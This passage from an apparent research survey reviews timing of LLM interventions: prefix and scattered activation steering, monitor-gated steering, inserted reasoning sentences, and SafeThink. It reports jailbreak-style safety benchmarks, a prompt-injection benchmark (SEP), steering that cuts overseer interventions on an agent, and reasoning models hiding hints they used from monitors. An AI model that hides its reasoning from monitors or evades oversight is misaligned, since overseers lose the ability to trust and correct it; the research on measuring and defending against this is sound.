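| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |

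Steering the whole prompt produced the concept most strongly but gave poor overall scores, so not steering the reply isn't enough to protect quality. Steering four tokens, two at each end of the prompt, gave the best overall score in all three models. The prompts averaged 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens were a fifth to a third of the prompt. The two scores in each cell are the best from separate settings, and a single setting may not achieve both.

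The difference was much larger in tests of general ability. On a shortened version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B answered 97% correctly without steering. Its accuracy fell to about 7% when Bao and colleagues steered the prompt and the reply, but only to 78–79% when they steered four prompt tokens. It was 93% when they used an ordinary prompt to ask for the same concept. On a shortened MMLU, the model scored 74% without steering, about 40% with the prompt and reply steered, 59% with four prompt tokens steered, and 64% with the ordinary prompt. On both tests, steering four prompt tokens reduced accuracy much less than steering everything, but more than using an ordinary prompt.

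### Prefix Steering

Bao and colleagues argue that vectors made for steering the whole text, including difference-of-means vectors, cannot simply be applied to a few prompt tokens instead, because the best directions for the two uses differ. Zhu and Zhu nevertheless got good results from ordinary difference-of-means vectors with Prefix Steering, which starts at the last prompt token and often stops there. The disagreement may come from the tasks, since making a model refuse or be polite probably takes less steering than making it mention an unrelated bridge.

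Zhu and Zhu tested four models, Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, on five tasks:

- refusing harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark
- replying positively to negative text
- replying politely to impolite text
- ending a mathematical solution with the answer in a box
- ending it with the answer in plain text

Capability was measured by accuracy on MMLU-Pro for the first three tasks and on MATH-500 for the two answer formats. Besides adding a vector, the experiments used COAST, which turns the activation to a chosen angle from the steering vector without changing the activation's length.

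In most of these tests, steering one or five tokens kept much of the control that full steering achieved and preserved more capability. On HarmBench with OLMo 3 7B, steering longer spans increased control only modestly and reduced capability more. In one example, steering only the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions led the model to begin its reply with "Sorry" and continue to refuse without further steering.

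Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, which makes it easier to get a boxed answer by prompting and harder to get a plain-text one.

#### Effects that appear much later

The format tasks are the most interesting evidence for lasting effects. Brief steering influenced the final line of the response, even though it ended before the model started its reasoning and the model could write up to 4,096 tokens. The judge accepted only a correctly formatted final line, so a mention of the format during the reasoning did not count.

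The way Zhu and Zhu built the vector helps explain this. They ran 50 mathematics problems with and without a formatting instruction, and took the difference between the average activations at the last prompt token. The vector therefore approximates what the instruction adds to that token. Adding it at the same token is rather like giving the model a compressed version of the instruction to use later.

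The source of the steering vectors may give Prefix Steering an advantage over full steering. The vectors for all five tasks come from last prompt tokens, but full steering applies them mostly to generated tokens, where they may fit less well. A vector averaged over the whole reply might improve full steering's results.

#### Comparison with schedules and adaptive policies

An abrupt cut-off might seem cruder than fading the vector out or adjusting its strength to the text. Zhu and Zhu tested this on OLMo 3 7B by comparing Prefix Steering with constant steering, linear decay, exponential decay and two adaptive policies:

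- DAS compares the probabilities of the next token with and without a strong trial push. It sets the strength to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how far they differ, with a maximum of 2.
- ACT uses a probe that estimates the probability p that the activation already shows the target behaviour, and sets the strength to 12(1 − p).

Some of these alternatives gave more control than a short prefix, but none consistently improved both control and capability. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but it also reduced capability more.

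The schedules deliver very different doses, so the comparison doesn't show that stopping abruptly is better in itself. By the formula given earlier, exponential decay over a 512-token reply delivers about 126 times the dose of a one-token prefix with the same starting strength. The search could also have missed the best strength for full steering, because each candidate strength for additive steering was ten times the one before. Full steering is probably more sensitive to such wide gaps because it repeats any excess at every token.

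### Why one steered token can replace several

Zhu and Zhu's explanation starts with a single attention head. A new prompt token adds a value and its weight to the head's average, and changing an existing token can have the same effect.

Suppose the last prompt token has a value of 1 and an unnormalised attention weight of 3, and an extra prompt token would have a value of 5 and a weight of 1. Together they would add 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8 to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight. If steering gives the last token a value of 2 and a weight of 4, it adds the same amounts by itself, so the head's output is the same without the extra token.

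The theorem requires a direction that changes the token's key, and so its attention weight, without changing its value. The match is exact for one query (one later token at one head) and for any other query that differs from it only in certain directions. For queries outside this set, the error bound grows in proportion to their distance from it. Adding more prompt tokens or steering more positions can shrink the set. In Zhu and Zhu's test on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, the match generally became less accurate as the number of tokens rose.

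#### Trading positions for strength

The same reasoning gives a rule for replacing several weak edits with one strong edit. If every steered token receives strength α, the matching strength for a single one of them is

β = α × (total attention weight on the steered tokens) / (attention weight on the chosen token)

If five steered positions have attention weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, steering only the first takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times the strength to match the effect of steering all five, and steering only the last takes ten times the strength. This is because steering shifts each token's value in proportion to the strength, and the head multiplies that shift by the token's attention weight. The five weights add up to 1, so steering all five at strength α has the same effect as steering only the first at 2.5α, since 0.4 × 2.5α = α.

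The match is exact if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. Otherwise, the error is at most a multiple of |q · Δk|/√d, where q is the query, d is the key dimension, and Δk is the change in a key per unit of steering. The rule therefore fits poorly for steering vectors that strongly attract or repel attention.

Both results assume that, apart from the edit itself, the representations of the context and of the current token stay the same. This stops being true during generation as soon as the steered model generates a different word. The rule also omits the direct effect of full steering on the current token. And because attention weights differ between heads, layers and later tokens, no single strength can match them all.

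Within those limits, the rule predicted correctly. Zhu and Zhu used 100 HarmBench examples to compare steering 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1 with steering one token at various strengths. Of the strengths they tried, the one given by the rule produced the smallest average difference in attention output. But a strength that reproduces the effect of full steering may also reproduce its damage, so they still chose strengths for the behavioural tests by measuring control and capability.

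### Is it better to steer early, or just briefly?

Every steered span in Prefix Steering starts at the last prompt token, so the short spans are always early too, and the experiments cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of position. A direct test would steer the same number of tokens at the same strength later in the reply.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to find features linked to step-by-step reasoning. They then told the model to answer directly and strengthened these features only at the first generation step.

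On GSM8K, this steering raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when prompted to reason. Gemma-3-4B rose from 8.4% to 74.0%, compared with 78.1% with the reasoning prompt. The other four models also improved greatly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, steering did not consistently help, but the reasoning prompt lowered accuracy in all six models.

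To test timing, He and colleagues applied the same one-step edit at different points in LLaMA-3.1-8B's answers to GSM8K problems. Earlier edits worked better. With one feature, the benefit dropped sharply after the first step and soon almost vanished, while with ten features it faded more gradually. Every edit lasted one step, so the advantage of earlier edits comes from their timing rather than their duration.

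The result may be specific to this task, though. Without steering, the model's direct answers averaged 17 tokens, and some ended after about three, so a later edit often came after the answer was finished. Steering worked by changing the first word. In one example, the most likely opening changed from symbols and numbers such as "$" and "16" to "Let", which often begins an explanation. Refusals have a similar decisive early point. We can't infer from this experiment when to steer a quality such as politeness, which a long reply can show or lose at any stage.

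*ILRR* (2026) reports similar evidence from a masked diffusion model, LLaDA, which it steered towards positive sentiment at different stages of generation. Steering worked at every stage, but its effect was much stronger in early denoising steps than in late ones. Since early steps are not the same as early words, the result supports the general point that steering works better before the output is committed, but not a claim about position in a sentence.

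### What carries the effect forward?

Zhu and Zhu's experiments leave open whether a brief edit lasts mainly through the stored keys and values or through the changed words.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that replacing one token's activation has little effect on the model's internal state at the next token, and concludes that steering has to be repeated to keep working. This appears to conflict with Prefix Steering, but it does not rule out a lasting effect in higher layers or through a change in the words generated. The next token's state was measured at layer 16, apparently the same layer as the edit, and in one condition the experimenters fixed the text in advance. With the text fixed, an edit made after layer 16 can reach the next token only in higher layers, so a small effect at layer 16 is expected.

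A cleaner test would steer the first token, keep the words the model writes, then recompute all the keys and values without steering. If the behaviour continued, the words alone would be enough to sustain it.

#### Steered states in the key-value cache

The key-value cache also helps explain why full steering can do increasing harm as generation continues. In every layer above the edit, the cache stores the steered keys and values, and later tokens attend to them. Each new token therefore receives the steering vector directly and more of it through attention to earlier steered tokens, so the effective dose can rise even though the nominal strength stays constant.

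In a conversation, the cache normally carries over from one reply to the next. After ten replies of 200 tokens, steering every token leaves 2,000 steered tokens in the cache, while steering one token per reply leaves ten. These tokens remain in context after the vector is switched off, when the model processes the user's next message. Damage can therefore build up from turn to turn. Tests that use a single request and reply, like those of Zhu and Zhu and of Bao and colleagues, would not detect this.

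Editing the cache can also be useful. Bao and colleagues report that their prompt-only vectors work mainly this way, and that limiting the edit to a few tokens disturbs the model's attention patterns less. Kang and colleagues (2026) propose intervening on attention, which Zhu and Zhu describe as following the contributions that a prompt makes there. A simpler precaution would be to turn steering off after each reply and recompute the cache from the text. This would require an extra pass through the text and would not remove any bad wording already in it.

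### Steering a random subset of tokens

One way to steer fewer tokens is to choose them at random throughout the text instead of concentrating them at the start. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steer each token independently with probability p. At p = 0.5, this applies the vector to about half the tokens.

With LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that full steering achieved, but keeping over 75% of the increase in fear and sadness required steering each token with a probability of 0.7. In Gemma-2 2B, repetition and perplexity both rose as the proportion of steered tokens increased.

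Eshraghi and colleagues chose the strength for steering every token and kept it at lower steering probabilities, so steering half the tokens also halved the expected dose. The small loss of control suggests that steering every token had already reached diminishing returns for toxicity. The result does not show that random gaps are better than steering every token at half strength, which would give the same expected dose. When they searched for the best strength at each probability, the best strength tended to rise as the probability fell, as one would expect if frequency and strength can partly replace each other.

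They also compared scattered steering with steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens, and scattered steering had more effect at the same p. For fear in LLaMA-3.1-8B at p = 0.5, its gain was roughly twice that of the 32-token window. This is weak evidence against early steering, because the window method decides at random once per text whether to steer. At p = 0.5, half of the texts receive no steering, which halves the window's average effect. The results at p = 1 would make a fairer comparison, although the two methods would still steer different numbers of tokens.

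### Learning token strengths from a prompt

Random steering ignores each token's role. Prompting seems to be more selective. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found this in *Steer Like the LLM* by treating a prompt as a steering method. They generated a reply with an instruction in the prompt, then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. For each token, the difference between the two activations is the steering that the instruction supplied.

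A prompt asking Llama-3.2-3B for sycophancy affected some tokens of its replies strongly and others barely at all. A constant steering vector therefore imitates a prompt poorly, even if it points in the right direction.

Their replacement estimates the strength for each token from its current activation:

h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

The vector w and the number b are learned, and α still sets the overall strength. If w·h + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the first token receives 2αv and the second receives nothing. Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations resemble those under the prompt, or so that the model becomes more likely to write the prompted reply. The training set can leave out replies in which the prompt failed, so the method can in principle do better than the prompt it copies.

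Heyman and Vandeputte tested the method on three benchmarks. It beat existing activation steering methods, especially among highly coherent replies, and compared well with prompting on AxBench and on steering a model's persona. They assume that the instruction acts mainly along one direction, but acknowledge that this isn't true of every instruction.

These findings qualify the analogy behind Prefix Steering. A prompt comes before the reply but can affect any part of it, because later tokens can attend to the prompt whenever it becomes relevant. One steered token might work the same way if it stores the right information. Otherwise, the behaviour depends on the model continuing the way the reply began.

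### Steering only when a monitor calls for it

A program can also wait to steer until it detects a problem. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses probes on 24 attention heads to estimate, after each token, the probability p that the answer is becoming untruthful. If p exceeds a threshold, the program deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering, which then stays on for the rest of the answer. The steering strength is p times a fixed coefficient, so p = 0.6 and a coefficient of 60 give a strength of 36.

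They tested several versions with LLaMA2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones.

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Every answer steered at a fixed strength | 76.1 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6 |
| Monitoring without backtracking | 62.1 |
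| Monitoring, backtracking and variable strength | 80.6 |
| Monitoring, backtracking and fixed strength | 82.1 |

Backtracking made the largest difference. Without it, monitoring did worse than no steering. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to steering that starts too late, after the answer has gone wrong. That explains why monitoring alone didn't improve the score, but not why the score fell below the unsteered one, so starting to steer abruptly in the middle of a sentence may itself do some harm.

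Varying the strength did not help on this measure, but it raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version from 43.0% to 48.7%. The full method raised the share of truthful answers from 66.8% to 93.9% but lowered the share of informative ones from 99.5% to 85.8%.

The threshold has to be chosen carefully. Performance varied little between 0.3 and 0.5 but dropped sharply at 0.6. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model was steered too much at 0.6, but this is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which a higher threshold triggers steering less often. It seems more likely that the monitor missed answers that needed correction.

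A good monitor may matter more than the exact vector. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used this kind of gated steering to reduce how often an overseer had to step in on an AI agent's work. With a Qwen model, steering removed most of these interventions in three runs of 200 scenarios each. Prompting the agent not to ask unnecessary questions increased the number of interventions every time, from 67 to 80, 65 to 66 and 72 to 82.

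With a Gemma model, steering along the intended direction reduced interventions by 63%, but steering along a control direction associated with style reduced them by 89%. Both used the same gate, so the timing it set appears to explain much of the reduction. But the control direction had almost no effect on Qwen, so we can't assume that any vector would work.

Choosing sensible moments also doesn't help if the vector's effect is unreliable. *ChainSearch* (2026) tried to steer a model towards correct reasoning on a synthetic arithmetic task. It steered before the first calculation, before every calculation, or at further points as well, and tested each version on 512 problems. More frequent steering changed more answers but mainly increased the number that got worse, because each extra edit could disrupt reasoning that was going well.

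### When continued steering still wins

Full steering sometimes gave more control than steering only a short prefix in Zhu and Zhu's tests, so it may be worth using when control matters more than capability. It also helps when the context works against the behaviour. When Bao and colleagues added instructions to avoid the target concept, steering the prompt and reply at full strength counteracted them best, but it also reduced benchmark accuracy the most.

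A long prompt can weaken the effect of steering only a few tokens. In Bao and colleagues' tests with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, full steering scored 0.70 on AxBench's overall scale for Gemma2-2B, against 0.39 for prompt-only steering. For Gemma2-9B, the scores were 0.75 and 0.58. The order was reversed for Qwen2.5-32B, with 0.90 for full steering and 1.08 for prompt-only steering, so small edits may work better in more capable models. In all three models, an ordinary prompt scored higher than either steering method.

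Continued steering is also a natural choice for features that the model has to produce repeatedly, such as verb tense. A model tends to continue a refusal after the first word, but one sentence in the future tense does not force the next to be. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered at every generation step and obtained the intended tense without degenerate text in 94% of open-ended sentences for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Grammatical aspect, such as "is driving" rather than "has driven", was harder to steer, with success rates of 66% and 51%. When the model had to repeat or transform a given sentence, success ranged from 18% to 73%.

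Klerings and colleagues found that steering for longer was not always better, since the strength, location and duration of steering all affected whether the text drifted off topic or degenerated. They measured success on single sentences, so we don't yet know whether steering briefly at each new verb could keep the tense consistent over a whole page.

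## When should a chain of reasoning be redirected?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between the question and its answer, and most interventions add text to that reasoning. A program can insert a sentence before the reasoning begins, or monitor the reasoning and insert one when something goes wrong. It can also end the reasoning early, make it continue, or steer the activations at selected steps.

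Several studies recommend intervening as early as possible. There is good evidence that an early intervention can be enough, but much less evidence that the earliest moment is best.

### A sentence at the start of the reasoning

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tests the simplest method, which is to insert text at the start of the model's reasoning. If a user asks for an itinerary without commas, the program begins the reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas", as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. The researchers compared this with the plain prompt and with a prompt that repeated the requirement as a reminder.

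On IFEval, a set of 500 prompts with checkable requirements, the inserted sentence raised accuracy over the plain prompt by 5.0 to 6.7 points for three models distilled from DeepSeek R1 (R1-Qwen), and by 3.0 points for QwQ-32B. For R1-Qwen-32B, it raised accuracy by only 1.9 points over the reminder.

Another benchmark, SEP, hides a stray instruction in the data the model has to process. The table shows how often each model correctly ignored it.

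| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in prompt | Sentence in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

The inserted sentence did not always work better than the reminder, but using both worked best in every model. Using both also gives the instruction more times, so a fairer test of position would compare the combination with a prompt that contains the reminder twice.

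The largest gains were in safety. With a plain prompt, the R1-Qwen models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests in XSTest. Starting their reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised the refusal rate by more than 40 percentage points, while the two larger models answered almost as many harmless requests as before. In a model already fine-tuned for safety, the gain was only 3 to 5 points.

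The paper suggests that the method works because the reasoning attends mostly to itself and very little to the prompt. Its attention maps support this, although they come from only a few examples. The sentence worked about as well in the second person as in the first, so imitating the model's own voice does not seem to matter much.

### A correction triggered by a monitor

A sentence added at the start affects every request, including those that don't need it. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) proposes a more selective method, SafeThink, for models that reason about images and text. After each reasoning step, a separate safety model scores the text so far from −1 to 1. If the score is below 0, the program discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model write the step again.

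In tests with requests designed to get around safety training, SafeThink reduced harmful responses from 63.33% to 5.74% in LlamaV-o1 and, on a different benchmark, from 69.07% to 5.65% in R1-Onevision. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, fell only from 65.20% to 65.00%. However, the monitor presumably intervenes rarely on mathematics problems, so this result is weak evidence about how much the phrase hurts accuracy when the program inserts it.

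The table compares SafeThink with other defences, averaged over five models.

| Defence | Harmful responses | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| No reasoning (ZeroThink) | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Shortened reasoning (LessThink) | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start (ZS-SafePath) | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

The fixed sentence acts earlier than any SafeThink correction but was much less effective. Besides timing, the two methods differ in that SafeThink discards the unsafe step and can intervene more than once.

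The wording of the correction matters too. In three models, sampling up to 20 alternative steps without the corrective phrase produced none that reached the safety threshold, but with the phrase two samples were enough. "Wait, think again" did not work, so making the model pause isn't enough.

GPT-4 suggested the candidate phrases after seeing unsafe reasoning from 500 samples. Ghosal and colleagues took these samples from the same four benchmarks they used to evaluate the method. They kept the samples separate from the test, but the chosen phrase may still work better on those benchmarks than on other harmful requests. The monitor can also miss problems that the text doesn't reveal. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only 25–39% of the time.

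### Is the earliest step the best one?

Ghosal and colleagues tested how long the monitor had to stay on by allowing corrections only in the first m reasoning steps. In three models, each tested on a different benchmark, harmful responses fell steeply as m rose from 0, and most of the reduction came within the first one to three steps.

Each setting includes all the earlier steps, so m = 3 allows corrections at steps 1, 2 and 3. The experiment therefore shows that later corrections add little when early ones are available. It didn't test later corrections alone, such as at steps 4 to 6, so we don't know how well they would work. The scoring would also have put them at a disadvantage, because it counted a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the answer contained harmful content. A correction at step 5 might produce a safe answer but leave harmful text in the first four steps.

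Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a few corrections leave the model's abilities largely intact, because the total change in the distribution of responses is at most the sum of the changes at the corrected steps. The same argument applies to any three steps, so it is a reason to make few corrections but not a reason to make them early.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* tests position better by putting the same safety sentence at the start, middle or end of the reasoning. In one comparison on XSTest, the model refused about 70% of harmful requests with the sentence at the start and about 50% with it later. It answered 96% of harmless requests with the sentence at the start and 98% with it later. Making the sentence longer and stricter raised refusals by only about 10 points and lowered compliance with harmless requests by more than 10 points, so placing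 the sentence early seems to increase control with less loss of compliance than strengthening its wording.

The first few words of a response can also determine how a model reasons. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) fixed the first two tokens of responses from Olmo-3-7B, a base model without reasoning training. Starting with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The cue works because of what followed it in the training data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of that data and retrained the model, accuracy on responses opening with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

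These results support intervening early when the aim is to start a particular kind of response, such as a refusal or a worked solution. Correcting an error in a solution may require intervening at a different time.

### Early tokens against selected tokens

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared early tokens with tokens chosen for their importance. A small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved mathematics problems with help from Qwen3-8B, a larger reasoning model. The larger model wrote one token at selected points, and the small model then continued.

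They selected tokens by how much the two models disagreed, using the cross-entropy

s = −Σ p(z) log r(z)

where p(z) and r(z) are the probabilities that the small and large models give to token z. Suppose the small model gives "=" a probability of 0.9 and "Wait" 0.1. If the large model gives them 0.01 and 0.99, s is 4.1. If it agrees with the small model, s is only 0.33.

The largest disagreements were most common about 5% of the way through a response and were no longer unusually frequent by about 20%. Even so, simply replacing the earliest tokens was not the best strategy. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

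| Tokens written by the larger model | Share of tokens | Accuracy | At least one of eight attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Random | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Earliest | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Largest disagreements | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Largest disagreements | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |

Replacing about 4% of the tokens, chosen by disagreement, worked better than replacing the first quarter of them. This may be partly because the small model had to finish alone after the first quarter, whereas the selective method could help again later. A third of the tokens that the selective method replaced were planning words, such as those that introduce a check, although planning words made up only 1.9% of the small model's own text.

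### Which sentences change the answer?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, also found that planning matters, using a method that needs no second model. They took a chain of reasoning and generated 100 continuations from just before a given sentence and 100 from just after it. They kept only the first group's continuations in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning, and compared the final answers:

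importance = KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of continuations with the sentence and in 40% without it, and answers 20 in the rest. The sentence's importance is then 0.75.

Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt, including those that return to an earlier step, influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But when Scalena and colleagues measured influence by forcing an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations changed the answer most. A calculation may supply the number the model needs to answer, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost certain.

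In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first pursued the wrong answer, 20, and its chance of finishing with the correct answer declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13, it began converting the number to decimal, and its expected accuracy rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this rise because the model had not yet done the conversion.

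Bogdan and colleagues based their main results on one model and 20 chains of reasoning from ten problems. Attention heads that focus on particular sentences also tended to focus on those involving planning, doubt or checking, but the correlation between this attention and a sentence's effect on later ones was only 0.22. The method measures the effect of replacements the model would write itself, and text inserted from outside may have less effect.

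### Answers settled before the reasoning

Some of a model's choices can be predicted before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. Before the first reasoning token, the probes scored a case with a tool call higher than a case without one in more than 90% of such pairs, for both models and both benchmarks tested.

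At the highest strength on one benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B away from calling a tool prevented 49% of tool calls, and steering it towards calling one induced a call in 62% of cases that would not have had one. The model's reasoning often justified the new choice. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music, but with steering it wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100.

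The probes show that information about the choice is present early, but the steering experiment does not show that the choice was fixed then. The vector came from activations before the reasoning, but the researchers added it throughout the prompt and response. The effect was also smaller when the model answered without reasoning, with 18% of calls prevented and 29% induced, possibly because reasoning gives the vector more chances to affect the choice.

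Early signals in a model's activations can influence its answer without determining it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read information about a calculation throughout the reasoning, but the model's answer when asked directly usually became stable and correct only near the end. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the direction associated with the answer from the activations changed whether the response was correct in up to 55% of cases for one model and task, but in no more than 23% for another.

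The choice of questions explains some of the apparent conflict with *Thought Anchors*. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved 25–75% of the time, so the outcome was uncertain at the start. Scalena and colleagues, who found that answers often settle in a single step, left out chains where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so neither study can show how often reasoning makes no difference. The best moment to intervene therefore depends on the question, and an easy question may have no useful moment after the reasoning begins.

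### Uncertain tokens as places to intervene

A program can look for open choices during generation by measuring the model's uncertainty about the next token. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy of the next-token distribution is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.5 nats when two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) found that the most frequent high-entropy tokens in reasoning were words such as "so", "but", "maybe" and "let", which often come where the reasoning could change direction.

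Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, applied classifier-free guidance, the method used in image models, only at uncertain tokens. They produced the contrasting prediction by adding "OUTPUT ERROR" to the context, so guidance moved the model away from tokens that this cue made more likely. The table shows average benchmark scores with an entropy threshold of 0.5.

| Model | No guidance | Every token guided | Uncertain tokens guided | Share guided |
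|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 21.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 31.2% |

Selective guidance did better than guiding every token in all five models. Some of the large gain for DeepSeek-R1-7B came from stopping repetition. On one science benchmark, the unguided model often repeated itself and scored 29%, against 52% with selective guidance.

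In a further test on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, guiding only uncertain tokens (those with entropy above 1.5) gave 78.34% accuracy, while guiding only the more confident tokens gave 71.67%. The researchers conclude that intervening at confident steps disrupts the reasoning. But there are far more confident tokens, so guiding all of them is also a much larger dose. A fairer comparison would guide equal numbers of confident and uncertain tokens.

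The random replacements tested by Shen and colleagues are better evidence that selection matters, because they did worse despite a larger dose. Shen and colleagues also found that disagreement between the models overlapped strongly with the small model's uncertainty, but some of this overlap comes from measuring disagreement with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the small model's entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models, so it tends to rise with uncertainty even when the models agree.

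*Test-time Prompt Intervention* (2025) checks uncertainty only at the first token of each reasoning step. If entropy exceeds 0.3, the method generates several versions of the step and keeps the best-scoring one. Checking only at the start of a step avoids interrupting a sentence, but it can't help when the model is wrong and entropy is low.

### Steering activations at selected steps

Activation steering can target the same decision points without inserting text. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran a base model alongside a version trained to reason. When the two predicted different next tokens, a sparse autoencoder identified the kind of reasoning step the trained model was about to take, such as checking a result. The researchers then steered the base model with a vector for that kind of step.

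For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering only about 5–12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models. With the largest pair, steering raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the trained model's 97.2%.

Further experiments, which changed one part of the method at a time, showed that both the position and the content of an intervention matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in both a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one. Steering at random positions made the smaller model worse than the base model (−8%) and recovered 28% of the gap in the larger one. Using a random kind of reasoning step at the right positions recovered 20–28%.

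The method depends heavily on the trained model, which supplies both of these choices. The method also recovered only 11% of the gap on average for models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that such models learn ways of reasoning that the base model lacks, so good timing alone can't produce them.

Steering can also make a model use a step it has already written. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds a vector to every token of a chosen step and finds that this can change whether the model uses that step to work out its answer.

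### Extending or ending the reasoning

Ending the reasoning early saves time, but it is safe only once the answer has settled. Scalena and colleagues used their probes to stop at that point. On MATH-500, this shortened the reasoning by a median of 35–55%, depending on the model, with little loss of accuracy, although the probes fired too early in 2–16% of chains. By contrast, the methods in the SafeThink comparison that removed or shortened reasoning regardless of its progress lowered accuracy by about 9 to 11 points.

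Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning before the point where its answer settled, and the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they altered only later numbers, it stayed the same in 95% of runs.

Extending the reasoning is useful only if the extra text changes something. Bogdan and colleagues cite earlier work in which sentences beginning with "Wait" led models to revisit their conclusions and improved accuracy. But the models Scalena and colleagues studied often rechecked an answer after it had settled, without any effect. Longer responses aren't necessarily better, either. Some openings Wang and colleagues tested produced responses twice as long as the "Okay" cue did, yet scored lower than the model with no cue.

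Other methods choose between these options as the reasoning develops. In *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), a person or a second model checks whether the steps are valid and the answer is complete, then has the reasoning model continue, stop, change direction or refine its work. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller to choose a strategy and a short phrase at every step while keeping to a length budget.

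### When late correction works

A late correction can work if the model has not yet settled on an answer. In the hexadecimal example, accuracy declined for seven sentences, then recovered when the model started a different calculation. If the existing text is misleading the model, removing it may help. SafeThink discards the unsafe step before inserting its phrase, and the monitored steering method of Cheng and colleagues also backtracks when it detects a problem.

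Persistent revision late in a chain of reasoning is a better reason for a monitor to intervene than a single early "Wait". *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that models usually first backtracked earlier in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Wrong solutions also had more late revision, even after the researchers adjusted for length. However, a hard problem could cause both the revision and the wrong answer.

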